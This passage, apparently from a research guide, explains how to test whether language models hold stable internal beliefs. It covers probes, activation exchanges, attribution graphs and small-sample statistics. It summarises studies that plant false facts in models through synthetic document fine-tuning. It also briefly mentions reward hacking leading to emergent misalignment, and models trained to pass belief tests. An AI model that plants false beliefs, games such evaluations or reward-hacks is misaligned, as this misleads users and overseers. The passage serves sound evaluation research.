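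For three small open models, the researchers built a graph for each version of a question and measured how much every feature's activation varied. They called the steadiest quarter *core* nodes and the most changeable quarter *variant* nodes. These are the average activations on a set of school science questions:

| Added word | Core nodes | Variant nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.051 |
| Polite | 0.168 | 0.106 |
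| Unrelated | 0.190 | 0.130 |
| Strongest insults | 0.172 | 0.134 |

Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that added words, especially toxic ones, redirect computation from stable reasoning towards features that are sensitive to wording. The variant nodes do become more active as the insults get stronger. But polite words reduced core activation slightly more than the strongest insults did, so the loss of core activation doesn't follow tone.

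The two groups also differ partly by construction. The researchers sorted the nodes by how much they varied across the added words, then measured how much they changed under the same words, so the groups would differ on this measure even if neither had anything to do with reasoning. Influence on the answer is a fairer measure because it was not used in the sorting, and the gap in influence was much smaller. Influence changed by an average of 40% for core nodes, 45% for randomly chosen nodes and 49% for variant nodes. Sorting the nodes with half of the added words and testing them with the other half would remove this circularity.

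Many of the changeable features probably just respond to the added word. In the examples the researchers inspected, the most active feature after "banana" was one for bananas, and after an insult it was one for insults. Words in a prompt will activate such features whether or not the features affect the answer. To show that these features cause the errors, a researcher would have to switch them off and check whether the correct answers return.

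An attribution graph describes a substitute model, in which transcoders replace the original model's feed-forward networks. In this study, the substitute's accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the original's in every condition, and the average difference was 1.8 points. But models with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual questions, and a graph is meant to explain an individual answer. Transcoders can also miss parts of the computation. Because they don't replace attention, a graph can show that attention carried a feature to a later token, but not why. Shimgekar and colleagues warn against treating such graphs as definitive causal explanations.

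For the question about sound, a tester might build graphs for several framings and look for a feature that is on the path to the answer in all of them, perhaps one for the absence of a medium. The tester would then suppress that feature in the original model, under framings not used to choose it, and check whether "No" becomes less likely each time.

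## Combining the results into a verdict

A tester may now have a flip rate, some answers about consequences, a frozen probe's AUROC and a count of answers changed by an exchange. Before using these to judge an unfamiliar model, the tester should check that the same tests give sensible results on models whose history they know. At least one of those models should be one that ought to fail, because a procedure that passes every model can't support a verdict.

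### Implanted facts as known cases

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created known cases by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine were *egregious*, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The rest were five plausible technical falsehoods, five false versions of events from before the model's training data ended, and five of later events.

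The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact. Prompting states the fact in a system prompt, and they used the most effective of 20 prompts Claude wrote. Mechanistic editing rewrites a small part of the weights so that, for example, the model links cake baking with 450°F instead of 350°F. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers used 40,000 of these per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

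To test generality, they set tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. A model with the cake fact had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they applied a truth probe trained on unrelated statements.

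| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed |
| Challenges | Failed | Failed | Mostly passed, but weak on egregious facts |
| Standard truth probe | Passed, except on the most egregious facts | Mostly failed | Passed, except on the most egregious facts |

One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had approved an abortion amendment in 2022, when they had rejected it. The prompted model answered that the amendment had passed, but gave the true result when the researchers told it to answer according to what it actually believed. Under the same instruction, the document-trained model still gave the invented result, 52% to 48%.

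A prompted fact should fail a test of stability, because the model's answer depends on a few lines of text that anyone can delete. Of the behavioural tests in the table, only the challenges exposed this weakness. Translation also missed it, because the prompted and document-trained models both gave answers consistent with their implanted facts about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

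The study also includes a failing case, in which the researchers told the model to *pretend* that a fact was true. The model did well on direct questions but poorly once they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. A tester could use the same control for the question about qualia, which has no answer key. If a model's ordinary denial of having qualia gives way to the same challenges as easily as a pretended claim to have them, the denial looks more like part of a role.

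Known cases should resemble the claim under test. Document training worked better for false facts that the original model rated as more probable, and this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. The silence of space is basic physics, so success with obscure news events is little evidence of how well a test works on that answer.

These cases are also less useful for checking an intervention. The researchers knew how each fact got into the model, but not whether a single internal variable carried it afterwards, and they did not swap activations to find out. Jayabahu's game is a better starting point because the experimenter sets the value that the answer should depend on.

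### Where the measures disagreed

The standard probe classified most prompted facts as true, although the model stopped asserting them when challenged. This may be due to aliasing. The probe's training questions had no misleading system prompt, so "true" and "supported by the prompt" had the same labels.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe. They used document training to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

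Without the implanted true facts as a control, a probe could succeed by detecting anything that came from synthetic documents. Even with that control, the model does not necessarily disbelieve a fact that the probe detects. The probe drew partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents also used words of surprise far more often than web text did, so the probe may have picked up some of that style.

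Behavioural tests can also disagree with one another. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. In the role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, a statement's probe score only modestly predicted whether the model would defend it. The defence rate rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for those scoring one standard deviation above.

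A low score on a challenge may also have nothing to do with the implant. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, document-trained models often stopped affirming the false ones. But a search result supporting the false facts shifted the original model's answers about as much in the other direction. Both models were responding strongly to evidence in the prompt, so a tester should put genuine facts through the same challenge and compare how far the scores drop for genuine and implanted facts.

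*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some earlier work on document training, argues that the metrics are the core problem, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The disagreements here fit that view and are a reason to report each result separately, since averaging a passed probe with a failed challenge would describe neither result.

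The verdict also depends on what the belief is meant to do. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted these tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. It mainly found that document training did not protect models from emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking. Anyone who needs that protection has to test for it directly.

### When developers train on the test

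A test loses value if someone has trained the model to pass it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small open models to treat any statement inside a marked part of the prompt as true. They measured the *belief rate*, the share of replies that act on the statement without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the rate for Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and to 0.86 after 10,000.

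They then rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate again, but they point out that the metric is harder to trust once a model has been trained against it. They therefore added an internal measure, the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how a middle-layer activation would affect the final layer. They used it to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up while the model answered. For a false statement in the marked section, these words were prominent in the original model, but in the trained model they were no more prominent than for true statements.

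These models still gave way under challenge more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. Their answers also depended entirely on the marked section of the prompt. A tester who kept that section in every framing might find a good internal variable, but would have to report that the result holds only when the section is present. Testers should also ask the developer whether training included similar challenges, and write new ones if it did.

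### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 40 are about nature. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the 100. Under the neutral framing, the model simply answers. Under the role framing, it plays a prankster who gives wrong answers about nature and honest ones about everything else. The tester trained the probe and chose its layer using other questions, all under neutral framings. The last column shows a different outcome for the same role.

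| Measure | Neutral | Role | Role, alternative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the original neutral prompt | 96 across rewordings | 60 | 60 |
| AUROC of the frozen probe for the correct answer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Answers changed by exchanging the probed component | 82 | 78 | 12 |
| Answers changed by an equally large random move | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The probe suggests that the model is more stable internally than its answers, 40 of which change with the role. Suppose the model's neutral answers are all correct. Then 40% of its replies under the role are wrong, and a probe that merely read the coming reply would have an AUROC of 0.60 for the correct answer. The actual AUROC is 0.93, so the probe is reading something much closer to the correct answer than to the reply.

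Exchanging the component changes nearly as many answers under the role as under the neutral framing, and about 16 times as many as a random move does, which shows that the replies depend on the component. Together, the results support the conclusion that the model represents the correct answer with a common variable in both framings, and that the role determines whether the reply agrees with it. This matches the prediction table's row for stable structure with a varying output.

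The total of 78 changed answers out of 100 could hide a weakness. If the exchange changed all 60 answers that were the same under both framings, it changed only 18 of the other 40. The tester should report the two groups separately and check the direction of each change. Moving the component from "no" to "yes" should make the prankster say "yes" about history and "no" about nature.

In the alternative outcome, the role probe's AUROC is 0.55 and the exchange changes 12 answers. With 50 questions of each kind, a 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.44 to 0.66, so the probe may be doing no better than guessing. The random move changes five answers, and whether the gap between five and 12 could be luck depends on which questions changed. If the five are all among the 12, seven questions changed only under the exchange and none only under the random move, which would happen by chance about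 1.6% of the time. If the two sets don't overlap, the chance is 14%. Either way, the component affects few of the answers, and the test doesn't show a common variable.

The failed probe and the failed exchange don't prove that the answer lacks stable internal structure. The probe reads one direction at one layer, and under the role the model may carry the same content along another direction, at a later layer or at a different token. The failed exchange adds less evidence than it seems to, because it used the same direction as the probe. If the tester picked the wrong direction, both tests would fail for that reason.

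The verdict on a common variable is "not shown" at this stage, and the next step is to refit the probe on prompts with the role. If the refitted probe scores 0.94 and exchanging its component changes 75 answers, the model has a usable variable under the role too. A probe trained on both framings can then show whether one direction works for both. If every such attempt fails at every layer, the case against a common variable becomes much stronger, although a linear probe could still miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly.

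### Choices that make the result credible

The results in the worked case are reliable only if the tester kept fitting and testing separate. If the tester had tried 32 layers and kept the one with the best AUROC under the role, the 0.93 would be partly due to picking the highest of 32 scores. The tester should set aside entire framings, not just questions, because a probe can learn features of the prankster prompt that recur with every new question. The tester should use these framings only after fixing the probe, the layer and the size of the edit.

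Repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. Suppose the tester asks each of the 100 questions in ten wordings and treats the results as 1,000 observations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey statistics for how much this overstates the evidence:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 122 independent ones. A simple remedy is to calculate one score per question and work out the uncertainty from the 100 scores.

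Questions can also be related to each other, for example if 20 of them are about acoustics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors in that case. With these errors, a group of perfectly correlated questions counts as a single observation, and a group of unrelated questions gets no adjustment.

A hundred questions is also a small number for standard methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, for fewer than a few hundred questions. The clustered version can fail as well. A Wilson interval is better suited to small samples, and gives these ranges for the worked case:

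| Result out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 96 | 90% to 98% |
| 82 | 73% to 88% |
| 78 | 69% to 85% |
| 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 12 | 7% to 20% |
| 5 | 2% to 11% |

These intervals describe how the results might differ with other questions of the same kind, but not with other roles. The tester used only one role, so adding questions would not help support a claim about role-play in general. Fifteen roles would be better but still few. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered methods, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

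The tester should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results from the test framings. Here, a pass might require an AUROC of at least 0.85 in every framing, an exchange that changes at least half the answers, and a random move that changes no more than a tenth. Other thresholds would be defensible, but without a rule, someone hoping for a positive result could describe 12 against five as "more than twice the effect of a random direction".

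The plan should also cover unusable answers. On questions about events after the training cutoff, Slocum and colleagues found that the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the document-trained model. They calculated belief rates only from the remaining answers. That is reasonable as long as the refusal rates appear beside the results, as they do in the paper.

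The tester should state in the final claim what they tested. For the worked case, the claim might be: "On these 100 questions, under neutral wordings and one prankster role, a direction at layer 20 carries the correct answer, and most replies depend on it." The claim "the model knows the answers whatever role it plays" goes well beyond the evidence.

### Testing without the weights

Most people who use a leading commercial model can't read or change its activations, but they can still measure flip rates, ask about consequences and challenge the answers. If the model fails these tests, its answers aren't reliable across the framings used, though it may still have a stable internal variable. If it passes, its answers held across those framings, but this doesn't show that a common variable produced them.

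Behavioural tests can still show more than whether a model's answers agree. In the implanting experiments, challenges separated prompted and pretended facts from most of those implanted by training on documents, without access to activations. An outside tester could compare how a model's answer, answers it gives while pretending, and ordinary facts it knows well hold up under challenge. If the model maintains the answer as it does the ordinary facts but abandons the pretended ones, simple role-play becomes a less likely explanation.

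Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Slocum and colleagues used such a service to implant facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The service didn't accept plain documents, so they trained on synthetic conversations. The implants worked especially well in the largest model. Outsiders can therefore create known cases in a closed model and find out which behavioural tests detect them. To go further, they would have to ask the developer to run a probe and an exchange to a plan they had fixed in advance.

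### From open models to the leading systems

Most of the evidence about internal structure comes from open models with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters, but the lessons about aliasing, frozen and refitted probes, and comparisons with random moves apply to models of any size.

The measured effects are much harder to extrapolate, because they change with model size in different ways. Belief in implanted facts stayed level or grew stronger as size increased from 1 to 72 billion parameters. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model extended an implanted belief to related ones but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter version changed the control beliefs less but did not always extend the implanted one. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found were nearly absent in their smallest model. A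 trend from any one of these studies would poorly predict how a leading 2026 system behaves.

Extended reasoning is another obstacle. A model that writes many pages before answering can state a fact early and reread it later, so an exchange at the end of the prompt may miss the point where the answer forms. Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning barely weakened the implanted beliefs in Qwen 3 32B. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. But they stopped at 1,200 tokens, because the model only repeated itself beyond that, and they leave open how more capable systems would behave.

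Developers are in the best position to settle this because they have the weights of their own systems. Anthropic's researchers helped write both *Believe It or Not* and the study of facts in the prompt, but the models tested were open ones and GPT-4.1, while Claude wrote the facts and judged replies. Anthropic has also traced how Claude does arithmetic, which shows that a developer can study its own model's internal steps, but that work covered one kind of calculation and not a range of roles and conversations. To reach a verdict on a leading system, its developer would need to run the frozen probe and the exchange on it, across framings that an outside tester had chosen, and publish both passes and failures.
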